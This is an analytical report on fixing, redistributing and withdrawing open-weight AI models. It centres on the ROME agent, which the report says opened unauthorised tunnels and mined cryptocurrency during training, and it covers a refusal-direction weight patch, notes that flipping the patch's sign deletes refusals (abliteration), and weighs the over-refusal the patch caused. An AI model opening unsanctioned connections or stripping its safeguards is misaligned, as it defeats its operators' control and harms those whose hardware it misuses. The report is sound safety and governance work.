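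The published results all concern ability in command-line work, tool use, web research and shopping assistance. The team also took 100 tasks from the logs of real iFlow CLI users and had experts compare ROME's work with that of four other models. The experts gave 40% of the marks for working functions, 20% for layout and the rest for code quality, structure and understanding of the request, so staying within permissions earned no marks. If the team kept the records of those runs, it could still count any unauthorised connections in them.

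FutureLivingLab writes on ROME's model card, under the heading "Production-Grade Safety", that it built the model with "deployment-grade safety guarantees in mind". In the technical report, the team wrote that "current models remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability" and that this limits their reliable use. It described safe behaviour as the objective of its new training data and promised a more systematic investigation later. The card presents this objective as though the team had achieved it.

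The team says ROME ran stably in production, which suggests it wasn't causing constant trouble. But the team's training metrics also looked normal while an agent was mining cryptocurrency. Someone choosing a model should take the model card's claim to mean that ROME had safety training whose effect is unknown.

### A patch that needs no retraining

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a way to change weights that takes far fewer resources. They work at NICT, a Japanese national research institute, and did not need the original training data to patch other people's published models.

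Their method relies on earlier research into refusal. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. When a safety-trained model is about to refuse, part of this arrow tends to point in a particular direction. To find that direction, Han and Takahashi ran about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts through the original safety-trained model and recorded each layer's arrow at the end of each prompt. For each layer, they subtracted the average arrow for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction **v**.

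They then changed the matrices *W* that produce the layer's output:

*W*_new = *W* + *λ* **v**(**v**ᵀ*W*)

For any input, the part of the output that points along **v** becomes 1 + *λ* times as large, and the rest stays the same. For small models, *λ* was 0.2, so a weakened refusal signal became 20% stronger. Finding the directions for a small model took one or two minutes on a single older GPU. The patch is a small file that fits any fine-tuned version of the same original model, and users can remove it.

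#### What fine-tuning had worn away

Han and Takahashi compared publicly available fine-tuned models, with and without the patch, to the safety-trained originals. They used 15 benchmarks, grouped into four scores out of 100. The table gives average changes in points, first from fine-tuning and then from the patch. Higher is better in every column.

| Original model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with hacking | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
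|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 versions) | −4.9, then +8.5 | −4.8, then +2.9 | +2.6, then −2.1 | −9.5, then 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 versions) | +0.7, then +3.5 | −2.3, then +9.0 | −20.1, then −1.9 | −9.2, then +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 versions) | +1.4, then +1.3 | −8.4, then +3.9 | −3.8, then −4.4 | −13.4, then +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 versions) | −2.3, then +5.6 | +0.1, then +3.1 | −3.5, then −7.6 | −8.5, then −2.5 |

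Fine-tuning usually damaged general ability more than safety. On average, the first safety score fell in only two of the four groups. The 4.9-point drop for the small Llama models is partly due to the sample, because one of the eight versions is Meta's raw model from before safety training. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points for harmful requests and 0.6 for hacking. Some of the other models were made by people who had set out to weaken the safeguards, so the averages don't measure ordinary fine-tuning alone.

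Individual models differ widely from the averages. Sushi-Coder, a version of the small Qwen model, lost 13.5 points on harmful requests, while Vikhr-Instruct, based on the small Llama, gained 6.2. A company that fine-tunes a model can't assume its version will lose the average amount.

#### Gains, costs and limits

For the small Llama models, the patch raised the safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. The safety gain came with larger drawbacks in the largest models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the average of their four scores fell slightly. Three of the small Llama models also did worse overall with the patch than without it.

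A more forceful version of the patch raised the small Qwen models' hacking score by 26.8 points. It also cut their score for accepting harmless requests to 4.6 out of 100, so they refused nearly everything. A developer that published only the first number would make the patch look very successful.

The patch's effect depends heavily on which prompts are used as harmless examples to build it. Han and Takahashi first used exam questions and requests that sound dangerous but aren't. When they replaced these with everyday instructions, the patch's overall effect on Vikhr-Instruct went from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5. On a Qwen model trained on harmful data, the same change improved the overall result but reduced the safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6.

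The scores are uncertain. Three AI judges labelled the replies, and all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. With a single judge, some of the safety gains turned into losses. The judges sometimes changed their label even though the beginning of the reply had hardly changed. Han and Takahashi built and tested the patch on different prompts, but both sets came from the same benchmarks, and they didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to it. They treat the size of the gains as a rough guide and recommend measuring each model with and without the patch before release.

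They didn't test the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model that the team built ROME from. Even if the patch worked on that model, it probably wouldn't stop the agent from opening a tunnel, because it strengthens a model's reaction to harmful requests and the ROME agent was working on harmless ones. Someone could try to find a direction that separates authorised connections from unauthorised ones, but, like the probe described earlier, it might only detect SSH.

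The same arithmetic can also remove safeguards. Changing the plus sign to a minus and setting *λ* to 1 deletes the refusal signal completely. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review their patches for misuse before releasing them. The review may not slow attackers much, since anyone with the original weights and a set of prompts can compute a similar direction in minutes.

### Repairs by other people

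Some repairs are uncontroversial because the developer and users want the same result. For example, a chat template is a small file that formats a conversation before the model reads it, and a mistake in it can make a good model perform badly. In January 2025, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, found errors in the chat template and end-of-reply marker of Microsoft's Phi-4 and published corrected files.

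A month later, the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning scores had hardly changed. It called the retraining a correction, and many users outside China would agree, but a Chinese regulator would probably say that Perplexity had damaged the model. DeepSeek could not prevent the change because it had released the weights under a licence that allows modification.

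The "Abliterated" model in Han and Takahashi's sample is a similar case with a less popular purpose. Its maker removed refusals from the small Llama model, presumably because they saw refusals as the fault. It scored 1.9 points below the original on harmful requests, while a version trained for the ordinary purpose of writing code scored 3.1 points below.

Nobody has the authority to decide which changes to an open-weight model are corrections. A hospital might welcome a version of ROME that asks permission before every network connection, while a hobbyist might find it unusable. A changed model is easier to judge if its publisher gives it a new name and describes the change precisely. Users can test a description like "asks before contacting an unlisted address" much more easily than "safer", and then decide whether they want the change.

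### After iFlow CLI closed

iFlow set the closure of iFlow CLI for 17 April 2026, three and a half months after the announcement of ROME, and published migration advice for its users. ROME's weights were still available in June. The model had therefore outlived the framework in which the team had trained it and put it into production.

The closure of iFlow CLI removed one of the three places where someone could correct ROME. While in service, the program automatically checked for updates, so a better hook could have reached many users quickly. Installed copies may still run, since the program can connect to a model on the user's own server. But iFlow no longer maintains it, and the source code is apparently not public, so outsiders can't easily take over.

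ROME's users can switch from iFlow CLI to another agent framework, since *Let It Flow* says that ROCK also works with SWE-Agent and OpenHands. Switching may lower ROME's performance. It also removes any protection that iFlow CLI's hooks provided, unless the user rebuilds it, so the user should repeat the safety tests.

Alibaba has continued to develop ROCK, so it can still fix faults in the sandbox manager. As of June, ROME's model card had no mention of revised weights. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files, so anyone can check whether the team has changed ROME's. ROLL's public repository has a similar record for the training framework.

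### How to judge a correction

Anyone who claims to have corrected a model needs to compare the old and new versions both for the fault and for performance on ordinary work. The procedure below would suit ROME and most other agents.

1. Reproduce the fault in the old version and record how often it occurs.
2. Apply one change and leave everything else the same.
3. Repeat the runs that produced the fault, and add some hazards that weren't in the training examples.
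4. Run ordinary tasks with both versions.
5. Publish both sets of results, including any that got worse.

The first step takes many runs when a fault is rare, but a saved sandbox can reduce that number. ROCK can store the state of a sandbox as an image and start new sandboxes from it. The ROME team could recreate the moment just before the tunnel command, give the agent the same history and let it continue 200 times. If the agent opened a tunnel in 40 of those runs with the old weights and in two with the new ones, the correction would clearly have worked in that situation. The team would still need ordinary runs to learn how often the agent reaches that situation.

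Outsiders can't test a correction to ROME's weights without the old version and the trajectories. But they can fully test a correction to the framework or sandbox, because they don't have to wait for the agent to misbehave. They can tell the agent to open a tunnel and check whether the connection fails.

If the correction involves retraining, the second step needs a control, because any extra training can change a model. The tester should train another copy on the same number of similar trajectories without hazards. If both copies open fewer tunnels, the safety examples may not be the reason.

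The ordinary tasks in step 4 should include some that require the action in question. A system administrator may well ask ROME to open an SSH tunnel, and a version that refuses has lost a useful skill. The tester also needs enough tasks to notice a loss. ROME scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. If the tester treats the two versions' scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

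√(2 × 0.574 × 0.426 / 500) ≈ 3.1 points

If a correction lowered ROME's score by five points, the drop could then be mistaken for chance variation. Comparing the versions task by task is more precise. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the old version solves, *c* the number that only the new version solves, and *n* the total. The net loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. If the new version loses 40 of 500 tasks and gains 20, the net loss is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the loss is probably real.

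The published results should identify the exact weights, framework version and network rules, because a change to any of them could alter the outcome. They should also include the number of runs. A developer that can't publish the trajectories can still give these details on the model card.

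## Getting a correction to copies already in use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about two days, without users having to do anything. It had finished rolling out the overly flattering update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday as a stopgap, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and needed about 24 hours to complete the switch.

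OpenAI has no such control over the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. It acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access after release. If OpenAI published a corrected version, each existing copy would stay the same until its owner replaced it.

Central control can also spread a fault. The flattering update reached ChatGPT users in two days by the same route as the repair, and OpenAI hadn't announced it because it expected the change to be subtle. People who run open weights don't get a faulty update automatically, but they also don't get a correction unless they hear about it and download it.

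### Who holds the copies

If the ROME team retrained its agent, confirmed that the new version opens fewer tunnels, and published the new weights, the old weights might still be in use in all the places below.

| Copy | Who has to act | How they would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Original repository | The developer | It made the correction |
| Quantised versions | Whoever converted each one | By checking the original page, unless the developer writes to them |
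| Fine-tunes and merges | Whoever trained or merged each one | The same way, though a merge can have several original pages to check |
| Hosted services | The host | From the developer, if it knows which hosts run the model |
| Applications fixed to one version | The application's developer | By visiting the model's page |
| Private copies | Each owner | From the news, or by chance |

By convention, each Hugging Face repository holds one checkpoint, and a checkpoint trained on different data goes in a new repository, according to Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions*. A ROME retrained on new safe trajectories would therefore get a new address, and programs that load the model by its old name would keep loading the old weights. The team could instead replace the files at the old address. Programs that request the latest files would then get the correction at their next download,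 but so would people who needed the old behaviour and had no warning of the change.

If the team chose a new address, it could put a banner on the old page. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a "new_version" field, which the owner has to fill in to make the old page display a link to the newest model in the series. In *Expose metadata link to next version of the model*, a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed such a link for an older Qwen model, and the model's owner accepted it. In *Optional*, another employee, Aarsen, made the same offer to a different owner but noted that some people prefer not to have the link.

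The banner shows only that a newer version exists, so a reader can't tell a safety correction from an ordinary upgrade. A program that downloads the model automatically won't read the banner.

Developers can also be slow to update their own pages. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on GitHub, where developers usually keep training code, with activity on Hugging Face for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after about 16 days on average, and some never did. In the most common pattern (39.4% of families), activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and often stopped on one while continuing on the other. The study compared the timing of changes but did not follow individual fixes, so 16 days is only a rough guide to how long a particular correction would take.

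### Seven quantised versions of ROME

Other people apparently made the seven quantised versions listed on FutureLivingLab's page. *iFlow-ROME-i1-GGUF*, from the Hugging Face user mradermacher, offers the model at several levels of precision. One of the files is 25.1 gigabytes and has its own hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. The page also gives instructions for running the model in about a dozen programs, several of which keep their own copy on the user's computer. The seven versions could therefore amount to dozens of different files and an unknown number of local copies.

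To pass on a correction, each converter has to download the new weights (about 62 gigabytes), convert them again, upload the result and tell users. If three of the seven did so, and one in five of their users then replaced the old file, the correction would reach

3/7 × 1/5 ≈ 9%

of the quantised copies, assuming that the seven versions are equally popular. Both fractions are guesses, but each extra person in the chain multiplies the result by another number below one.

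Some chains are longer, such as the one behind *gpt-oss-120b*, which the user 66ton99 repacked from LM Studio's conversion of OpenAI's model. LM Studio makes software for running models locally, and a fix from OpenAI would have to pass through it first. The page's family tree lists OpenAI's model as the base but omits LM Studio, so it wouldn't show that this copy might share any fault in LM Studio's conversion.

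Some converted files appear to stay out of date for years. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, is built on llama.cpp. In 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp fixed a mistake in how converted files split text into tokens, but files made before the fix had to be converted again. Two years later, Patodiya tested 305 files in Ollama's official library and found that 26 still lacked the necessary setting (*Broken on Arrival*, 2026). Fourteen of these worked anyway. The other twelve, all versions of one small programming model, did badly, though Patodiya didn't establish that the missing setting was the cause.

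Patodiya also found seven files that could hardly program. Six solved none of 164 standard tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. Ollama's library was still serving five of the seven unchanged in October 2026, two months after the first test, with no warning on their pages. Users would notice this kind of failure within minutes, but a converted ROME that occasionally opened a tunnel would be much easier to overlook.

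One of the broken files was available from four places, one on Ollama and three on Hugging Face. Two of the Hugging Face uploads, under unrelated names, were byte-for-byte identical to the Ollama file, and the third had the same weights but different metadata. Searching by hash would find the two identical uploads but miss the third. A developer who warned only Ollama would leave all three Hugging Face uploads uncorrected.

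#### Testing each conversion

A corrected model can lose its correction, or stop working, when someone converts it. Patodiya rebuilt five of the broken files from the original weights and got the same numbers, so nobody had damaged the files. Most of them failed because the converter had skipped calibration, which runs sample text through the model to find the weights that need the most precision. With calibration, one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from completing no tasks to completing between 76 and 113 at three of its precision levels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family worked without calibration, so a method that works for one model may not work for another.

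The files that accompany a model's weights also affect how well it works. Two converted versions of a DeepSeek programming model lacked the chat template, and supplying it raised their scores from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101. If a developer corrects a fault by changing the template, copies converted without the template will lack the correction.

Patodiya's quick test takes about 30 seconds of computing per file and would catch a broken conversion, but it can't detect a behavior such as opening tunnels. Ruling out that such a behavior occurs as often as once in 1,000 runs, for seven versions of ROME, takes about 21,000 clean runs in total. These would cost around $175 for the GPU and $560 for the sandboxes at the prices used earlier. The ROME team could easily afford that, but a volunteer who converts models as a hobby probably wouldn't pay it.

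### Why fine-tunes don't inherit a fix

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its parent's weights and has no connection to the parent afterwards. For example, a weight might be 0.50 in the original and move to 0.58 in the copy during fine-tuning. If the developer later changes the original weight to 0.47 to correct the model, the copy's weight stays at 0.58.

Faults pass from a model to its derivatives because they are already in the weights when someone copies them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts developed against unrelated models. A derivative can therefore keep a weakness for years after the developer has fixed it in the original model.

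Let *W* stand for all the original weights, *F* for the changes made by fine-tuning and *C* for the developer's correction. The fine-tuned model is *W* + *F*, and its owner can add the correction in three ways:

- Repeat the fine-tuning from the corrected weights, *W* + *C*. This takes the original training data and about as much computing time as before, and the second round may weaken the correction.
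- Subtract the old original from the new one to get *C*, then add it to the fine-tuned weights, which gives *W* + *F* + *C*. In the example, the weight becomes 0.55. This takes minutes and no training data.
- If the fine-tune is an adapter, a small file of changes that users load on top of the original, attach it to the corrected original. The sum is again *W* + *C* + *F*.

The second and third methods take little compute, but they aren't guaranteed to work. Adding two sets of numbers doesn't add their effects on behaviour, because each layer of the network transforms the output of the layer before it. The fine-tuning may also have changed the weights that the correction depends on. The refusal patch described earlier shows the risk, since three of the eight small Llama models did worse overall with it.

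If someone merges a ROME derivative with an unrelated model by averaging their weights, and only the ROME derivative gets the correction, the new average contains *C*/2. This halved change could have almost none of the full correction's effect or nearly all of it.

Whichever method owners choose, they have to repeat the test for the original fault and their own tests of ordinary performance. Most owners won't have a test for unauthorised connections unless the developer publishes one.

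### Hosts, pinned applications and private copies

A commercial host can correct a model for everyone who uses it there by replacing the weights on its servers, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT users. Contacting one large host could therefore correct more of the model's use than contacting hundreds of individuals. ROME had no commercial host in June, so this route wasn't available.

Some hosts also distribute their own packages. NVIDIA's *gpt oss 120b* page offers OpenAI's model under NVIDIA's licence and states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. Someone who downloaded that package would probably look to NVIDIA for updates, so OpenAI would need NVIDIA to pass on a warning.

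An application can load a model by name or pin it to one exact version. Pinning is good security practice. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who takes over a trusted account could replace a popular model with a malicious one. A pinned application would not load the replacement, but it would not load a correction either. Copies stored on the user's computer cause a similar problem because programs can keep loading them without contacting the hub.

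Keeping the pin is safer than unpinning everything, which would let anyone who took over the ROME team's account send new weights to every user. Someone then has to decide when to move the pin, so they need to hear about the correction.

Nobody knows how many private copies of ROME exist. June's rate of 62 downloads a month would give about 370 downloads in six months, but one person may download a model several times or copy it to a hundred machines. For open models in general, Patodiya cites an internet-wide search that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language model services open to the public, about half of them running Ollama. The search couldn't detect copies on laptops or behind company firewalls.

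Some owners don't want a correction. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Better notices would help careful owners, who are still worth reaching because an agent could harm them too by mining cryptocurrency on their hardware.

### Flagged models that stay in use

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens after a public warning. The researchers took 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026, then searched for the models' names in public code, software packages, derivatives and web applications.

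| Where flagged models appeared | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub repository | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub repositories that named one | 5,040 |
| Software packages from such repositories | 185 |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419, with 22,963 downloads |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

One small model that classifies the mood of a text had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. Protect AI had flagged it because its file could run hidden code on the computer that loaded it. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

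Nguyen and his co-authors analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how developers used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check on where a model came from or whether its file matched a known hash. Where the patterns included a condition, it decided which model to load or whether to download it again. In 261 places, developers had left out or switched off a safeguard that the loading software offered.

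The flags concern unsafe files and hidden backdoors or code, not a model's ordinary behavior. When a scanner finds code that shouldn't be in a file, the owner can often fix the problem by saving the same weights in a safer format. No scanner can tell from the weights that a model tends to open tunnels. ROME's weights are already in Safetensors, a format designed to hold numbers and not executable code, so a file scanner would probably pass them. Nobody could repeat the count for badly behaved agents either, because no list of them exists.

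The study has other limits. A name in a repository doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and the one that appeared most often was a model Hugging Face uses for automated tests. Some automated flags may be wrong. The study also covers a single point in time, so it can't show how many projects dropped a model after the warning. It does show that many references remain despite a warning on the model's page, even when the fault is well understood and a safer format exists. A fault in behaviour is harder to demonstrate and repair, so a correction would probably spread more slowly.

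### How ordinary software carries fixes

If ROCK had a flaw that let agents bypass its network rules, Alibaba could distribute a fix through existing channels. It would publish a new version and an advisory listing the affected versions. The program pip-audit checks the packages on a computer against such advisories and reports any match. GitHub's Dependabot can also propose the update in a project's code, and the project's tests then show whether the update breaks anything. Developers still have to accept the update, and many are slow to do so, but they can learn about it without visiting ROCK's website.

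ROLL's users can follow its releases and security notices on GitHub. Users who have modified their copy have to add any fix by hand, so they are in much the same position as the owner of a fine-tuned model.

Model weights lack most of these mechanisms. A software package lists the other packages it needs, which lets a tool trace them, but a fine-tuned model may not name the parent whose weights it was built from. Software versions are also ordered, so an advisory can cover everything before 1.5.1, whereas ROME's page gave no version number. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers get no warning when they load a model with a known flaw.

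Since June, Hugging Face (2026) has let developers publish models from an automated build system without storing a password there that an attacker could steal. Hugging Face copied this feature from software packaging. The same build system could also help with corrections by converting the new weights, testing each conversion and uploading those that pass.

These differences are a reason to correct a fault in software when possible. A better default network rule in ROCK could reach every team that updates the package, including teams that run the old version of ROME or another model.

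### Tools for tracing and warning

#### Signatures

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can then use the developer's public key to check that the files are complete, unaltered and from that developer. But both the faulty and the corrected versions of ROME would pass this check. A signature helps with updates only if the developer also publishes a signed list of versions to avoid and the user's software checks that list before loading a model.

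Quantisation changes every hash, so the original signature doesn't cover a converted file. Whoever converts the model would have to sign the new file and record which version they started from and how they converted it. Patodiya's rebuilds suggest that outsiders could verify such a record by repeating the conversion and comparing the weights.

#### Lineage records

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model and say whether theirs is an adapter, merge, quantisation or fine-tune. Hugging Face recommends this for quantised versions, and ROME's page lists seven because their uploaders did it. The ROME team could write to all seven owners in an afternoon. But the list includes only models whose uploaders named ROME as the base. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) had to look for each model's origin in its card, its repository or a paper.

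*Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a fingerprint, computed from a model's weights, that a developer could use to find undeclared relatives. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, a Qwen model and its altered versions scored at least 0.999, even after quantisation to four bits, removal of up to 30% of the weights, or merging. The fingerprint probably wouldn't show which relatives have the correction, because a corrected and an uncorrected ROME should both match almost perfectly. A second measure in the same paper changed more after heavy alterations, but it wouldn't identify a particular fix either.

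Training a model on a document raises the probability the model assigns to it, and later generations should inherit part of the increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* compares these increases to try to work out which model came from which. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model could use this method to check that the contractor used the agreed base and that later updates still descend from it. But the method requires the fine-tuning data, and the ROME team kept its data private.

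#### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it would name the exact base version, datasets, software and licences. If every ROME derivative had one, a company could quickly search its records for the faulty version.

Nguyen and colleagues want to pair these lists with machine-readable records of known flaws. The VEX standard already does this for software, marking each product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. On the day a developer announces a fault, most fine-tuned models would have to be marked "under investigation" because nobody would have tested them yet. That entry would still be useful for alerting owners that a test is due.

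#### Warnings from hubs and developers

Hubs are well placed to warn people because their records show which accounts uploaded declared derivatives. A hub could notify those accounts when a developer marks a release as a safety correction. It could also return a warning with each automated download of the old version, which would reach applications that a banner doesn't. But a hub can't see copies that people have already downloaded, and Siddiq and colleagues found that enforcement of security measures was uneven across the five hubs they examined.

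Developers can build a mailing list by requiring users to log in and share an email address before downloading, though this reduces users' privacy and convenience somewhat. The list won't include anyone who gets the model from another source, as most users of quantised versions do.

### Update clauses in licences

A few licences require users to try to keep their models up to date. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which requires users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. Google's original 2024 terms for its Gemma models had a similar requirement. Google has since revised those terms, so users' obligations depend on which version applies to their copy.

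| Licence | Must users update? | What else matters for a correction |
|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | They must make reasonable efforts | The licensor reserves the right to update the model electronically |
| Original Gemma terms | They must make reasonable efforts | Google reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms |
| Apache 2.0 | No | People who distribute changed files must say that they changed them |

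These clauses are weak. Reserving the right to update a model doesn't enable a licensor to change a file on someone else's computer, and the licensor can't tell which version a private user runs. It is also unclear what "latest version" means for someone who has fine-tuned the model. OpenRAIL-M requires people who share a derivative to pass on its restrictions on use, but the duty to update isn't one of those restrictions.

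A strict duty to use the latest version could also do harm. A hospital may have spent months testing one version, and automatic replacement would invalidate those tests. Users of GPT-4o would have been better off skipping the April update. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, later moved to a licence without that duty.

Apache 2.0, the license for gpt-oss and many other open models, doesn't require users to update, but it does require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the attribution notices in its NOTICE file. A developer could include the address of its advisory page in that file, so that people with third-hand copies have somewhere to check for corrections.

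A more workable clause would require people who share a derivative to name the exact version they started from and give a contact address. Outsiders could check whether they had complied, and the developer would know whom to write to. The clause would still be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts, and some companies would avoid a model with a non-standard licence.

### A release checklist

Most of what makes a correction deliverable has to be in place before the first download. A developer releasing an agent like ROME should:

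1. Give the release a version number, publish a hash for every file and sign the list.
2. State on the model card whether corrections will replace the existing files or appear at a new address.
3. Set up an advisory page that people can subscribe to, and put its address in the model card, the NOTICE file and the information that converters copy into their own files.
4. Publish tested quantised versions at the most popular levels of precision, with the conversion recipe and calibration data. Users will then depend less on volunteers.
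5. Publish the conduct tests, so that people who fine-tune the model can repeat them after a correction.
6. Ask people who share derivatives to fill in the base model field with the exact version, and keep a list of hosts and converters with a contact for each.
7. Record which version of the training code produced the weights, as Ajibode and colleagues recommend, and keep the intermediate checkpoints and data needed to retrain them.
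8. Ship agents with a version of the sandbox and framework that checks for advisories, and let users decide when to install an update.
9. Practise with a harmless update. If only two of seven converters have followed after a month, the developer knows that it will have to contact the others directly in an emergency.

When a correction is ready, the notice should list the affected versions and the derivatives the developer has tested, and describe the fault and how often it occurs. It should also include a temporary measure, such as a firewall rule, for people who can't change their weights yet.

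## Withdrawing a model and deciding who is responsible

A developer with no correction to offer can still stop distributing the model by deleting the weights from its own page and asking hubs and commercial hosts to remove their copies. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button" because copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

### What withdrawal can still achieve

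Withdrawal makes a model harder to find, which can matter a lot for a young model because most of its downloads may lie ahead. At 62 downloads a month, ROME would get about 370 in its first six months and about 740 in the following year. If withdrawing it after six months stopped 80% of the following year's downloads, that would prevent about 600, more than the total up to then. The 80% is a guess, and the figure would be lower among people who want a model because it is dangerous, since they will look for another copy. Withdrawal therefore protects better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

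A host that runs the model can stop all its customers from using it at once, if it agrees to.

Withdrawal also warns people, provided the developer explains why. A user whose program can't find the weights may assume a technical problem and switch to a mirror. The developer should leave the page up without the weights and use it to describe the fault, list the hashes of the affected files and name any replacement. It should also keep a private copy of the weights so that researchers can test a later correction.

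### WizardLM-2, 2024

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, on 15 April 2024, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. The team apologised the next day for having "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, in a post that Android Authority reproduces. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), company policy required a safety board to approve every model before publication. Nobody had yet found a fault in the model when Microsoft deleted it.

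Several people had already downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, kept serving WizardLM-2 and had the testing firm Vijil check it for toxicity. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the model passed an average of 98.3% of the tests across nine categories, compared with 89.5% for the model it came from. OctoAI also reported an average of 92.9% for an older Mixtral model, but that model's nine scores average 98.5%, so WizardLM-2 did no better than that one. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but the test at least gave users more information than the deletion had.

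Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* shows that one of the copies still had 9,808 downloads in a month in mid-2026, about 160 times ROME's figure. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) lists the model as having had no provider since 18 November 2026, so commercial hosts apparently offered it for 31 months after Microsoft deleted it. OpenRouter doesn't say why service ended, but the last provider may simply have run out of customers for an old model.

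### VibeVoice, 2025

Microsoft's second withdrawal followed actual misuse. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released a speech generator on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice doesn't describe the misuse, though the page warns elsewhere about impersonation and fraud.

A volunteer's timeline on GitHub (2025) dates the first community backup to 4 September, the day before Microsoft reopened its repository without the code. In an earlier version of its notice, Microsoft (2025) promised to keep the repository disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Closing the repository could not have prevented all such use, because the MIT licence let anyone share copies.

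The larger of the two speech models, with 7 billion parameters, also disappeared from Microsoft's pages but remained available elsewhere. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* is a mirror that combines the weights with the restored code. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* shows that a converted version was still online in August 2026. In May 2026, Microsoft still linked to the smaller model's weights and had disabled only the online demonstration. The withdrawal therefore delayed a determined user by perhaps a day and made them search for the mirror.

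A government can remove a hosted model much more completely than an open-weight one, because customers have no weights to fall back on. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 over security concerns.

### The EU's exemption for open models

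Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires large companies to get separate permission. A provider that charges for the model also loses the exemption.

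The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence, as TechCentral.ie notes. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the Act's usual threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example because it has many users. The provider of such a model has to report serious incidents, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them.

Training ROME took about 6.6 × 10²³ operations by the earlier estimate. That is far below that threshold but above 10²³, the level at which a text model generally counts as general-purpose under the guidelines. If ROME's licence qualifies, its developer must produce a copyright policy and a data summary, but a user wouldn't learn about the tunnel from either.

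### When a modifier becomes a provider

The guidelines also cover companies that change someone else's model. A modifier normally becomes a provider if

*C*_modification > *C*_original / 3

where *C* is the amount of computation. For ROME's base model, a third is about 2.2 × 10²³ operations. The ROME team's additional training on 800 billion tokens took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, or 7% of that. If an unrelated company had done the same work on Qwen3, it probably wouldn't have become a provider, unless its reinforcement learning used a great deal more. (The ROME team was affiliated with Alibaba, so the Commission might treat its work as further development of Alibaba's own model.)

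Most fine-tuners are even further below the limit. Training ROME on 10,000 safe trajectories would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations and cost $150 by the earlier estimate. A fine-tuner would become a provider only after about 11,000 times as much training, which would cost around $1.6 million.

This rule is easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Removing a model's refusals ("abliteration") takes very little computation. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Almost all of their makers would fall below the limit. Someone who modifies an ordinary model and exceeds the limit takes on duties only for the modification.

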